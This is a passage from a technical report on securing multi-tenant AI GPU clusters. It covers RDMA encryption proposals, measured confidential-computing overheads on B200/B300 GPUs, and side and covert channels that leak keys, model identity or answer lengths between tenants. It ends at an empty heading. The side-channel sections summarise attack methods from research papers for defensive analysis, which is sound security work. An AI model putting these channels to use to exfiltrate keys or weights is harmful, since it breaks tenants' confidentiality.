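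These are the cards' maximum Ethernet speeds per port, not measured encryption speeds. In slides for the Hot Chips (2025) conference, NVIDIA advertised "line rate network encryption" for the ConnectX-8 without specifying which protocols this covers.

### What researchers have built

The sRDMA proposal would protect native InfiniBand as well as RoCE. A program gives the network card a secret key for each connection and chooses whether the card authenticates only the header, authenticates the whole packet, or also encrypts the data.

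sRDMA adds a small header for the authentication code. Three unused bits in the standard header indicate its presence and the length of the code. If all three are zero, the packet is an ordinary one. The routing header stays the same, so switches can forward protected packets as usual.

The design also limits how much memory the keys use. sRDMA can store one key for a whole protection domain and derive each connection's key from it, using the port addresses and queue pair numbers at both ends. From the sizes that Taranov gives, the memory needed for 100,000 connections is:

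| Method | Keys | Counters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | 1.6 MB | 1.6 MB | 3.2 MB |
| sRDMA, one key per connection | 1.6 MB | 1.0 MB | 2.6 MB |
| sRDMA, one key per protection domain | 16 bytes | 1.0 MB | 1.0 MB |

sRDMA's extra header takes 16 bytes per packet, compared with 32 for IPsec. Taranov and colleagues built the prototype on a Broadcom Stingray card with eight Arm processor cores and measured its latency and bandwidth. Their tests show that the protocol works on a programmable card, but they are a poor guide to the speed of a dedicated chip. None of NVIDIA's current card documents lists sRDMA.

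Bedrock puts its defences in programmable switches and uses no encryption. The switch has a table that matches each server's network address to the port it connects to. If a tenant forges a packet with a victim's address, the packet arrives at the wrong port and the switch drops it.

This check cannot distinguish two users on the same server. Bedrock therefore runs small programs in the server's Linux kernel that record which process owns each queue pair. They replace the destination's queue pair number with the sender's, and the switch nearest the destination restores the original. This supplies the sender identity that RoCE packets lack, so an attacker cannot send packets to another user's connection.

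The switch can also log RDMA requests, count how many different memory keys each machine tries, and block a machine that appears to be guessing.

Xing and colleagues estimate that a programmable switch costs $2.70 per Gb/s of capacity, compared with $13.80 for a programmable network card from the same vendor. They report that Bedrock transfers data at normal RDMA speed. It would stop many of the injection attacks in ReDMArk and NeVerMore, but it depends on the network being trustworthy. An attacker who taps a cable can still read everything, and one who takes over a switch can turn off the checks.

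*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, a May 2026 paper from Chalmers University of Technology and the defence company Saab, describes an Intel Tofino switch programmed to encrypt RDMA data with AES-128. The Tofino has no encryption circuits, so the program replaces much of the AES calculation with table lookups.

Each 16-byte block has to go through the switch ten times, once for each round of AES. A packet with 128 bytes of data therefore takes 80 passes, and one with 4,096 bytes would take 2,560. The team measured these speeds:

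| Data per packet | Highest speed with negligible packet loss |
|---|---|
| 16 bytes | 0.37 Gb/s |
| 32 bytes | 0.76 Gb/s |
| 64 bytes | 1.83 Gb/s |
| 128 bytes | 1.90 Gb/s |

With 256 bytes per packet, the switch lost 18% of packets even at 0.03 Gb/s. The program for 384 bytes did not compile. Unencrypted RDMA writes between the same computers reached 37.2 Gb/s.

The security is also weak. The switch encrypts every block separately with the same key, so identical blocks produce identical ciphertext, and an eavesdropper could spot runs of zeros in a gradient. The design does not detect altered or replayed data. The cable from the sending server to the switch carries plaintext, and the receiving computer has to decrypt the data in software.

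These results do not show that the system is viable for an AI cluster, although the paper calls it viable for production use. Intel has also been phasing out the Tofino since 2025. Encryption circuits in network cards are a better option because they work at link speed and can protect the first cable too.

### From a protected GPU to the network

Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing mode on B200 GPUs blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between the network card and GPU memory. Data therefore has to go from the GPU to its host CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU.

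Suppose a GPU in server A has read a prompt, and a GPU in server B will write the answer. If the tenant distrusts both operators' host software, the KV cache has to make this journey:

1. The GPU in A encrypts the cache and copies it to a bounce buffer in shared memory.
2. The processor in A decrypts it into the confidential virtual machine's private memory.
3. The program in A encrypts it again, with a key that only the program in B shares, and puts the ciphertext in shared memory for the network card.
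4. The network card in A sends the ciphertext to the card in B, which writes it to shared memory there.
5. The processor in B decrypts the cache into private memory, then encrypts it for the GPU and puts it in another bounce buffer.
6. The GPU in B fetches the cache and decrypts it.

Asad and Grunseid describe the overall route. The two programs encrypt the data they exchange because an ordinary network card cannot read private memory. IPsec on the card could not replace this encryption, because the host software could read the plaintext in shared memory before the card encrypted it.

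RDMA usually depends on *pinned* memory, which the operating system keeps at a fixed location so that a device can access it at any time. Asad and Grunseid's confidential virtual machines could not use pinned buffers for the GPU, so transfers had to use the ordinary encrypted PCIe path. That path runs at about 10 GB/s per GPU, while a 400 Gb/s network card can carry 50 GB/s. One processor core does the encryption for each GPU, and adding more threads did not make it faster.

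If eight GPUs split the 21 GB cache of a 64,000-token prompt evenly, each would hold about 2.6 GB. At 10 GB/s, the cache would take 0.26 seconds to leave the first server's GPUs and another 0.26 seconds to enter the second's, though the two steps could overlap. A direct transfer would take about 0.05 seconds with a 400 Gb/s card for each GPU. These times are illustrative calculations, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers.

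Many services can avoid this delay by keeping each copy of a model within one server. Eight B200 GPUs have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, ten times the size of the example model's weights. The service would then have to process prompts and generate answers on the same server instead of using a separate group of servers for each task.

Large training runs need more GPUs than one server holds, so they don't have this option. Suppose two servers each train a copy of the example model and combine their 140 GB of gradients after every update. Each GPU would send and receive 17.5 GB, which takes at least 1.75 seconds through the encrypted path and 0.35 seconds with direct transfers. Training software can hide some of this time by sending gradients while the GPUs are still calculating, but this is harder when the transfer takes five times as long.

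### Whether TDISP has removed the block

TDISP could allow direct transfers again by admitting both the GPU and the network card to the confidential virtual machine. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system. The ConnectX-9 datasheet lists SPDM but neither TDISP nor IDE. NVIDIA describes both as part of the Vera Rubin platform, so the card may still support them. No public source confirms that customers can use direct transfers between a network card and a GPU in confidential mode.

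Direct transfers would also require the tenant to trust the card, which would handle plaintext. The tenant would need to verify the firmware and make sure the operator does not control the card's encryption keys. The card would need IPsec, PSP or Ultra Ethernet's security layer to protect the data on the network. Native InfiniBand has no equivalent, so the data would leave the card in plaintext.

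Encrypting in the GPU would avoid the need to trust the network card. *Secure Message Transport (SMT)* lists this as one possible direction. The GPU would encrypt the data with a key shared only with the destination GPU, and the network card would carry the ciphertext over either network. The GPU would have to let the card read at least the memory holding the ciphertext, and NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks such access.

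## What link encryption costs

Confidential computing slows a GPU server in three ways. Large transfers take longer because the hardware or software has to encrypt every byte. Each command from the processor and each small exchange between GPUs takes a fixed amount of extra time. Some features, such as addition inside the NVSwitches, stop working.

Calculation hardly slows down, because the GPU works on plaintext in its own memory. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. How much a workload slows down therefore depends mainly on how often data and commands leave the chip. Published losses range from almost nothing to more than half of throughput (the number of tokens or training examples processed per second).

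Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell confidential computing or its hardware. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang at Phala. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports results from Tinfoil. NVIDIA has also tested its own GPUs. These tests switch on the GPU's confidential mode and the confidential virtual machine together, so they measure the combined overhead, not that of link encryption alone.

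Asad and Grunseid provide the most useful tests for separating the costs. They ran the same models on one host with eight B200 GPUs and the same disks, changing only the protection. They also restarted the machine between runs, because an earlier test without a restart had shown a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%.

### The cost per byte

Asad and Grunseid tested NVLink on four of the GPUs. In an all-to-all, each GPU sends different data to every other GPU.

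| Test | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Write by copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Read by processing cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Write by processing cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a short write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

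The copy speeds are far above what one GPU can send, presumably because they add up the traffic between all pairs of GPUs.

The last column corrects an error in the paper, which gives the loss for both collectives as 10%. The drop from 185 to 156 GB/s is 15.7%, and the drop from 149 to 130 GB/s is 12.8%. Asad and Grunseid attribute their lower figure to collectives hiding part of the delay by overlapping transfers. The raw numbers don't support this, since collectives lose about as much bandwidth as plain copies.

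Encryption may not cause all of this loss. Verma and Drean found that in confidential mode, large NVLink transfers kept 89% of their speed on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper, although Hopper sends this traffic in plaintext. The comparison is rough because the two generations differ in other ways, but it suggests that confidential mode slows transfers even without link encryption.

PCIe, where the processor does the encryption in software, loses much more bandwidth. Yin and Wang found that copies to a B300 slowed from 55 to 11 GB/s, though separate programs copying in parallel reached a combined 34 GB/s. One GPU's share of the example model would take 0.3 seconds to load without encryption and 1.6 seconds with it, or 0.5 seconds with encryption and parallel copying.

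Standard software can load data far more slowly than the link allows. In confidential mode, the default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 59 GiB, in Yin and Wang's tests. Their own loader, which prepared eight parallel connections in advance, took 8.4 seconds. The difference matters to services that often switch models or restart after failures, though not to one that loads a model once a week.

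The standard advice to use pinned memory for fast copies to a GPU also stops working. In Verma and Drean's tests on a B300, pinned copies became slower than ordinary ones, falling from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11, while ordinary copies fell only from 19.2 to 15.0.

### The cost per command

The processor controls the GPU by sending it commands, each of which typically starts one calculation. Asad and Grunseid found that a command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, about 12 microseconds more. They propose a simple model:

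added time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

They applied it to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. A 9-billion-parameter model on one B200 answered eight requests at once, so each step produced eight tokens. Throughput was 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it:

8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.5 milliseconds per step without protection

8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.8 milliseconds per step with protection

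The difference is about 2.3 milliseconds, close to the 2.2 milliseconds calculated from the model for 185 commands at 12 microseconds each. The step takes 50% longer, which cuts throughput by a third. With more requests, the GPU does more work per step but receives about the same number of commands. The same delay would add only 15% to a step that normally took 15 milliseconds.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Asad and Grunseid got 185 by dividing the measured delay by 12 microseconds, so the predicted and measured delays had to agree. Their synthetic test is a better check because its design fixes the number of commands at about 181. The model predicts an extra 2.2 milliseconds for that test, but the measured delay was 3.7 milliseconds. The figure of 12 microseconds per command is therefore only a rough guide, and the delay per command rises with the number of GPUs.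 Asad and Grunseid measured 31 microseconds per command on an eight-GPU system, and Verma and Drean also found that the overhead roughly doubled from one Blackwell GPU to several.

The evidence is stronger for the remedy, which is to use CUDA graphs. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of commands that the processor can start with a single command. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole synthetic step as one graph, protection added 4% to its duration instead of 140%. Real serving software usually splits each step into many smaller graphs, so it gets only part of the benefit.

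Yin and Wang attribute the lost time to small copies rather than commands. They profiled vLLM on a B300 and found 1,138 copies that each took about 1.4 milliseconds longer with protection on, which together accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. They ruled out commands as the cause because running vLLM without graphs slowed the protected and unprotected systems equally. Asad and Grunseid's division could not have shown this, because it counts any time lost to slow copies as extra commands. The two teams used different models and versions of vLLM, and each explanation may be right for its own system.

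They also agree that confidential mode makes the GPU wait between steps. Serving software normally starts the next step while the GPU is still sending the chosen tokens back to the CPU, but in confidential mode this copy blocks the program until it finishes, even though the tokens take up only a few hundred bytes.

SGLang, another serving program, lost 34 to 39% of its throughput this way on one B200. A patch moves the copy to a separate thread so the main program can continue. This cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the patched software lost less than 1% at up to 32 simultaneous requests, though it lost 6.5% in one test with long prompts and answers.

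vLLM users can get part of the benefit by changing one setting. Yin and Wang told vLLM to finish each copy before it started the next step, which raised protected throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. That recovered 57% of the gap to the unprotected speed of 4,522. Most of what remained was the ordinary price of working in sequence, since the unprotected system reached only 4,153 with the same setting.

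The overhead is larger for techniques that need more communication with the processor. In speculative decoding, software predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

### Why tensor parallelism costs more

Exchanges between GPUs also have a fixed delay. Verma and Drean measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds for each small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper sends its NVLink traffic in plaintext, so encrypting the link cannot be the main cause of this delay. They suspect NVIDIA's security firmware, which is closed source.

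With tensor parallelism, the example model performs 160 all-reduces per step. The following estimate assumes that each all-reduce has the fixed delay once, that NVLink carries 900 GB/s, and that encryption lowers this by 16%:

| Work | Data sent per GPU | Time added by encrypting the bytes | Time added by fixed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one token | 4.6 MB | About 1 microsecond | 1.6 to 2.4 milliseconds |
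| Reading a 4,000-token prompt | 18 GB | About 4 milliseconds | 1.6 to 2.4 milliseconds |

The overhead per byte matters for long prompts, while the fixed delay matters most when a server generates answers for only a few users. Verma and Drean saw this pattern with the model Kimi K2.6 in vLLM. With encryption, a single request kept 59% of normal throughput when the model was split over four GPUs and 46% when it was split over eight. At 128 requests, the figures were 73% and 68%.

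Good software seems to avoid most of the fixed delay. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, on eight GPUs and lost about 3% of performance to protection. At that load a step took about 12 milliseconds, so protection added only about 0.4 milliseconds. Fewer than 40 delays of 10 microseconds fit in that time, which is very few for a large model. Their software used graphs and its own all-reduce method, which probably explains the small loss.

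Expert parallelism sends less data. It suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many small networks, called experts. Each GPU holds different experts, and each token goes only to the GPUs that hold the experts it uses. Operators can combine this with data parallelism for the attention blocks, so that each GPU computes attention for its own users' requests without an all-reduce.

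Suppose eight GPUs process 800 tokens. Under tensor parallelism, each layer requires two all-reduces, and each GPU sends 1.75 times the full set of activations in each one, for a total of 2,800 tokens' worth per layer. Under the combined arrangement, each GPU starts with 100 tokens. If each token needs four experts on other GPUs, the GPU sends out 400 copies and returns about 400 results for other GPUs' tokens, for a total of about 800. Its messages can also be larger and less frequent. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* attributes better use of fast links to this pattern, in tests without encryption.

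Asad and Grunseid's measurements also support this. As prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss rose from 9.0 to 14.5% with tensor-parallel attention and fell from 11.1 to 1.9% without it. However, the first test used MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs and the second used the larger Qwen3.5-397B on eight, so the tests differed in more than how they split the model. The opposite trends are stronger evidence than the gap between the two results.

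Tenants can also split a model over fewer GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight, the loss fell to 1.5%, and the four GPUs delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. This works only for models that fit in the smaller group's memory.

### The loss of multicast

With multicast, an NVSwitch copies one GPU's message to all the others, and the same hardware can add up values during an all-reduce. NVIDIA describes a multicast method that completes an all-reduce in two steps for any number of GPUs, while a ring of eight GPUs needs 14. The multicast method can be nearly three times as fast, with the greatest gain for small messages, such as those GPUs exchange while a model generates an answer.

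Blackwell's confidential mode turns multicast off because, as Verma and Drean explain, the switches are outside the trusted area. The GPUs go back to doing all-reduces by passing messages to each other and adding the values on their own cores. Copying is less of a problem than adding, because a switch could in principle copy an encrypted message without reading it if all the receiving GPUs had the same key.

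Losing multicast in confidential mode can also disable faster code that hardly needs it. SGLang has a routine that combines an all-reduce with the calculation that follows it. The routine requested multicast memory, so in confidential mode the software fell back to slower, separate steps. NVIDIA patched the routine to use ordinary shared GPU memory instead.

None of these studies measures the loss of multicast separately, and the low overhead figures for serving may exclude most of it. Asad and Grunseid used the same all-reduce method with and without protection. NVIDIA ran its unprotected baseline without an SGLang option that speeds up collectives and can use multicast. A tenant whose unencrypted system depends on multicast could lose more performance than either result suggests.

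### Why the published results differ

This table converts the results to lost throughput. A step that takes 13% longer, for example, means about 12% less throughput.

| Source | Workload | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving on 4 or 8 B200s, 2,048-token answers | Patched SGLang | 1.5% on 4 GPUs, about 3% on 8 |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving on 8 B200s, 256-token answers | Patched SGLang | 14% |
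| Asad and Grunseid | Serving on 1 B200 | Unpatched SGLang | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | Serving on a B300 server | Patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | Serving on 1 B300 | vLLM, default settings | 13–27% |
| Verma and Drean | Serving on 8 B300s | vLLM, default settings | 30–57% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on 8 B200s, 16-bit numbers | Megatron | 10–12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on 8 B200s, 8-bit numbers | Megatron | 19% |
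| Verma and Drean | Training on 8 H200s or 8 B300s | NeMo AutoModel | 18–32% |

Differences in software explain most of the variation in serving overhead. The patched systems lost a few percent of their performance, and the unpatched ones lost 13% or more. Yin and Wang used a single GPU, so their result doesn't include NVLink encryption. Verma and Drean also tested software that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode, and its delay per token rose by as little as 1%.

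The loss also shrinks as answers get longer. In Asad and Grunseid's tests with 1,024-token prompts, it fell from 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token ones. Reading the prompt involves large all-reduces that use the full bandwidth of NVLink, and a long answer spreads that slowdown over more tokens. The 1% came from a single run. Repeated runs of the same test showed a loss of about 3%, so differences of two points between their single runs mean little. A chatbot that writes long replies would lose much less than a service that reads documents and returns a short label.

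NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 throughput results reach that level. The average loss is just under 4%, which is still small and close to what Asad and Grunseid found with similar software.

The training results are harder to reconcile. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of their loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs. But Verma and Drean's H200 servers lost 18 to 32% with plaintext NVLink, about as much as the 21 to 30% their B300 servers lost. Something other than NVLink encryption must have caused most of the H200 loss, perhaps the fixed overhead of commands and copies.

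Losses also depended on the type of training and were largest with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. LoRA needs less computation per step than full training but almost as many commands, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. Llama 3.3 70B lost 30% with LoRA and 21% with full training. Verma and Drean ran each training test once per mode, and nobody has published results for the same training job on both teams' software.

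### Encryption without dedicated circuits

Older results reported much larger slowdowns. In 2025, Lee and colleagues studied training on Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for confidential computing across several GPUs, so they imitated the encryption with programs that ran on the GPUs' ordinary cores. On four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

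GPT-2 XL slowed down the most because its gradients went out in 142 all-reduces per step. On four GPUs, each GPU performed 12 encryption or decryption operations per all-reduce, or 1,704 per step. Grouping gradients into larger batches cut the number of all-reduces and reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times. These figures do not apply to Blackwell, which encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware, but sending fewer, larger messages still helps there.

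A calculation from the same year gives a much lower cost. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, a report on hardware that could verify how AI chips are used, estimated how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt all its NVLink traffic. They assumed about 50 operations per byte for AES-256 and 25 for authentication:

900 billion bytes per second × 75 operations ÷ 1,980 trillion operations per second = 3.4%

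Petrie and Aarne round this to about 3% and call it an order-of-magnitude estimate. The estimate assumes AES could run at the H100's top speed for 8-bit arithmetic. The chip reaches that speed only in matrix multiplication, and AES consists mostly of table lookups and XORs, which the matrix units cannot do. Encryption on the GPU's general-purpose cores would therefore take a much larger share, as Lee and colleagues' slowdowns suggest. The estimate is more useful as a sign that dedicated encryption circuits need not be large compared with the rest of the chip.

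## What an encrypted link still reveals

Encryption hides the contents of a message, but an observer can still see when it crossed the link, how large it was and often where it went. AES-GCM does not hide a message's size, because it adds only a short tag. Drawing conclusions from these patterns is called *traffic analysis*.

In the example model on eight GPUs, each GPU sends about 4.6 MB over NVLink for every token. If 9.2 GB leaves a GPU in one burst, the prompt had about 2,000 tokens. When the server handles one request at a time, a burst of 4.6 MB then follows for each token of the answer, so counting the bursts gives the answer's length. Over PCIe, the chosen tokens return to the processor at four bytes per request, so an encrypted copy of 40 bytes would suggest ten active requests, unless the driver pads it. These calculations are illustrative and assume that the observer knows the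 model.

The destination of a message matters most in mixture-of-experts models, because it hints at which experts a token needs. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) warns that leaked expert choices could expose users' prompts. It does not explain how to obtain those choices from a side channel, and it describes its contribution as mainly theoretical. *MoEcho* (2025) uses four side channels on CPUs and GPUs, and reports that they leak keywords from prompts and every token of the responses. Someone watching an encrypted NVLink would learn less, because each GPU usually holds several experts and handles many users' tokens at once.

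Totals alone can reveal information about a model's input. *CipherGenome* (2026) studies a mixture-of-experts model for DNA. A classifier given only the number of tokens each expert received assigned sequences to the correct one of 16 groups of organisms 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

Anyone who taps a cable or controls a switch can observe these patterns directly, but another tenant has to infer them from their effects on shared hardware. A *side channel* leaks a victim's information through such effects. In a *covert channel*, one program deliberately produces them to send messages to a cooperating program. For example, malware inside an isolated virtual machine could pass a stolen key to a program outside.

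### Contention and counters on NVLink

Contention occurs when two programs slow each other down by using the same hardware. In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) used contention to send messages between two V100 GPUs joined by NVLink. The sending program copied 1.25 MB across the link to send a 1 and did nothing to send a 0. The receiving program timed its own 256-byte copies, which took about 28,000 clock cycles when the sender was idle and 68,000 when it was copying.

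Zhang and colleagues report a speed of 33 kilobits per second in their published abstract and 45.5 in a May 2024 version of the paper. They also recorded delays on the link while four molecular-simulation programs ran. The recordings looked different from each other, but the team had not yet trained a classifier to tell them apart.

Several of the same researchers extended this work in NVBleed the following year. They tested an NVIDIA DGX-1 server with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s, and found two sources of leakage, contention and the performance counters that programmers use to find out why their code is slow. Some of these counters record NVLink activity, and the team used them to work out the format of NVLink's packets.

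NVBleed's contention channel carried 70.59 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78%. At that speed, a 256-bit encryption key would take less than 4 milliseconds to send, but the example model's 140 GB of weights would take about six months. The channel therefore threatens keys and passwords much more than it threatens whole models.

The team also trained a classifier to identify which of 18 scientific and deep-learning programs a victim was running. The best F1 score was 97.78%. An F1 score combines precision, the share of the classifier's identifications that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose a classifier labels 50 recordings as program A and is right about 45 of them, for a precision of 90%. If the test contained 60 recordings of A, the classifier found 45 of the 60, for a recall of 75%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

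2 × 0.90 × 0.75 ÷ (0.90 + 0.75) = 0.82

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a classifier can't score well by labelling everything A. With several programs, researchers usually average the scores. A score of 97.78% means few mistakes, but the classifier only had to choose among programs it had seen in training, and a real victim could be running something else.

The spy and the victim were in the same virtual machine in that test, and also when the team identified which 3D character the graphics program Blender was rendering, with an F1 score of up to 91.56%. The Blender attack still scored above 88% when the spy and the victim were in separate virtual machines on Google Cloud, which is the result that matters most for rented clusters. The spy learned which of several known scenes the victim was rendering, without reading any of the victim's data.

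NVIDIA had already restricted access to the counters after an earlier attack. *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the flaw as one that might let a local user access application data through the counters. Since version 418.43 of the Linux driver, only administrators can read them by default. But NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* support page says root always has access, and a tenant is normally root in their own virtual machine. The restriction therefore does little to protect one tenant from another, though it does protect users of the same machine from each other. The NVBleed team switched to an older driver to regain access to the counters.

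Nertney and Mandakolathur write in their white paper that confidential computing mode disables the counters because they could reveal what the GPU is doing. They do not specify whether this includes the counters for NVLink traffic. A developer mode, CC-DevTools, keeps the encryption but re-enables the counters, so a tenant should check which mode is active. The mode of the neighbour's GPU matters too, because a neighbour who is spying reads the counters on their own GPU.

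### The cache of another GPU

In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues also spied on one GPU from another in NVIDIA's DGX servers, but through the L2 cache, which holds recently used data. A program on one GPU can use another GPU's L2 cache by reading that GPU's memory remotely.

The spy fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and then times how long the data takes to reread. Slow reads show where the victim's data has pushed the spy's out. The team used this pattern to identify the program on the other GPU. They also extracted a machine-learning workload's hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training.

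Used as a covert channel, the cache carried about 4 MB/s, roughly 450 times the rate of NVBleed's channel. At that speed, sending the example model's weights would take less than ten hours.

### Page migration between processor and GPU

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a Grace processor to a Hopper GPU over NVLink-C2C. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly. If it reads the same region often enough, the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster.

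The hardware counts these reads with 256 *access counters*, arranged in eight sets of 32. When a counter reaches 256 reads, it alerts the driver, which moves a 64 KB page. Programs can't read these access counters, which are separate from the performance counters in NVBleed. But when an operator divides a GPU among tenants with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, all the instances share the access counters.

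This sharing creates a covert channel:

1. The receiver reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, then waits.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough other pages to push out the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver makes its remaining reads. If the page moves, the bit was 0. If it stays, the receiver's count was lost and the bit was 1.

The channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5% errors when it used two sets of counters.

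A second channel relies on the driver, which the tenants' containers also share. When one tenant keeps the driver busy, another tenant's pages take longer to move. As a covert channel, this reached 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but it worked in only about half of the runs. It was more useful for spying:

| What the spy inferred | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of 25 GPU programs was running | About 94% accuracy |
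| Which of 20 language models was running | F1 score of 93.7% |
| The same, with a classifier trained at one cloud provider and tested at another | 72% accuracy |
| Which processor benchmark was running, even if the victim did not use the GPU | Up to 89% accuracy |
| How many tokens a small model had processed | Wrong by 4.6 tokens on average |

The model tests probably overstate the risk to a typical AI service. The test across providers used features of the burst of activity when a model loads, and the token estimate depended on signals from a program starting and shutting down. A commercial service normally loads its model once and then answers requests for hours, so a spy who arrived later would miss the loading burst and would not get a shutdown signal after each answer. The token test also covered only 20 prompts, processed one at a time.

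NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leakage is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that the attack does not require tenants to share an NVLink connection. They are right, since the leak comes from the shared counters and driver. NVIDIA's description of the leakage as coarse is fair for the attacks the researchers carried out.

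They suggest giving each GPU instance its own counters and isolating each tenant's use of the driver, but they tested neither. NVIDIA's vGPU software can give each tenant a separate driver, but it does not support Arm processors such as Grace.

### Timing through the processor's memory

Tenants with separate GPUs and no NVLink can still affect each other. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a spy on one GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in the processor's memory and timed each read. The reads slowed down when a victim on another GPU wrote to the same processor's memory.

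The size of the effect depended on how many different memory pages the victim touched. At a constant 4 GB/s, writing to a small region had almost no effect, while writing to a large one added about 80 nanoseconds to each of the spy's reads. The IOMMU has to look up more address translations when a GPU touches more pages, and these lookups apparently compete with the spy's reads for the memory controller. Turning address translation off removed the signal, and turning it back on restored it. Turning translation off would be a poor defence in a shared cluster, because the IOMMU also protects tenants' memory.

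The covert channel carried only 20 bits per second with few errors, but that is enough to send a 256-bit key in 13 seconds. The spy could also rank a language model's answers by length from how long the slowdown lasted. When the team controlled the answer lengths, the Spearman correlation reached 0.99, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. When the team let the model end its own answers, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

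The spy could sometimes tell whether a model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be shorter than answers. Its balanced accuracy was 0.955 for one small Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. For a larger Qwen model, it was 0.65 and 0.82 in two of three runs. The method failed on a Mistral model, which answered the disallowed requests at full length.

The attack needs several conditions:

- The victim's GPU must write to the processor's memory steadily, at more than about 2 GB/s in the team's controlled tests. This happens when a model is too large for the GPU and keeps part of its data in the processor's memory.
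- The memory must already be busy. A spy can create this load, but the operator might notice.
- Requests must be at least a couple of seconds apart, or the spy cannot separate them.

Even then, the spy separated the requests properly in only six of nine runs with the larger models. It did no better than chance in any of four tests against vLLM with LMCache, a common tool that writes KV caches to the processor's memory in short bursts. The GPUs were workstation and server models without NVLink, so the numbers may not apply to a B200 server.

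### Which protections would stop these attacks

In the table, the attacker is another tenant. "Tested" means the researchers ran the attack with that protection in place or in an equivalent setup. The other answers are inferences from how each attack works.

| Attack | Link encryption | Disabled performance counters | Partitions | One tenant per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVBleed, through contention | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Probably, if tenants share no link (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
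| NVBleed, through counters | No (inferred) | Yes, if the tenant cannot turn them back on (inferred) | Probably, if tenants share no link (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Dutta and colleagues, through a cache | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes, if they block access to the other GPU's memory (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues, through page migration | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No, for MIG instances (tested) | Yes (inferred) |
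| Song and colleagues, through processor memory | No for NVLink, which the servers lacked (tested); unclear for PCIe | No (tested) | No, even with separate GPUs (tested) | Yes (inferred) |

Link encryption does not stop these attacks because the spy times its own reads and copies, or reads counters on its own GPU, instead of reading the victim's packets. The two tenants still compete for the same hardware when the link is encrypted.

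Current confidential computing might block the processor-memory attack by accident. Song and colleagues found no signal when data went through a bounce buffer, and NVIDIA's confidential mode still uses bounce buffers for PCIe. Direct access through TDISP could bring the signal back if it lets the GPU write to many different pages, but nobody has tested either case.

Newer hardware should make contention on NVLink harder to exploit. On servers with NVSwitches, each GPU has its own links to the switches, so tenants in separate partitions would share only the switch chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also point out that links as fast as the GH200's 900 GB/s connection are harder to saturate. No one appears to have repeated the NVBleed attacks on a server with NVSwitches.

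Giving each tenant a whole server is the most reliable protection, because no other tenant shares the server. But the operator can still measure traffic patterns at the switches, and anyone who taps the network between servers can observe them too.

### Padding and constant-rate traffic

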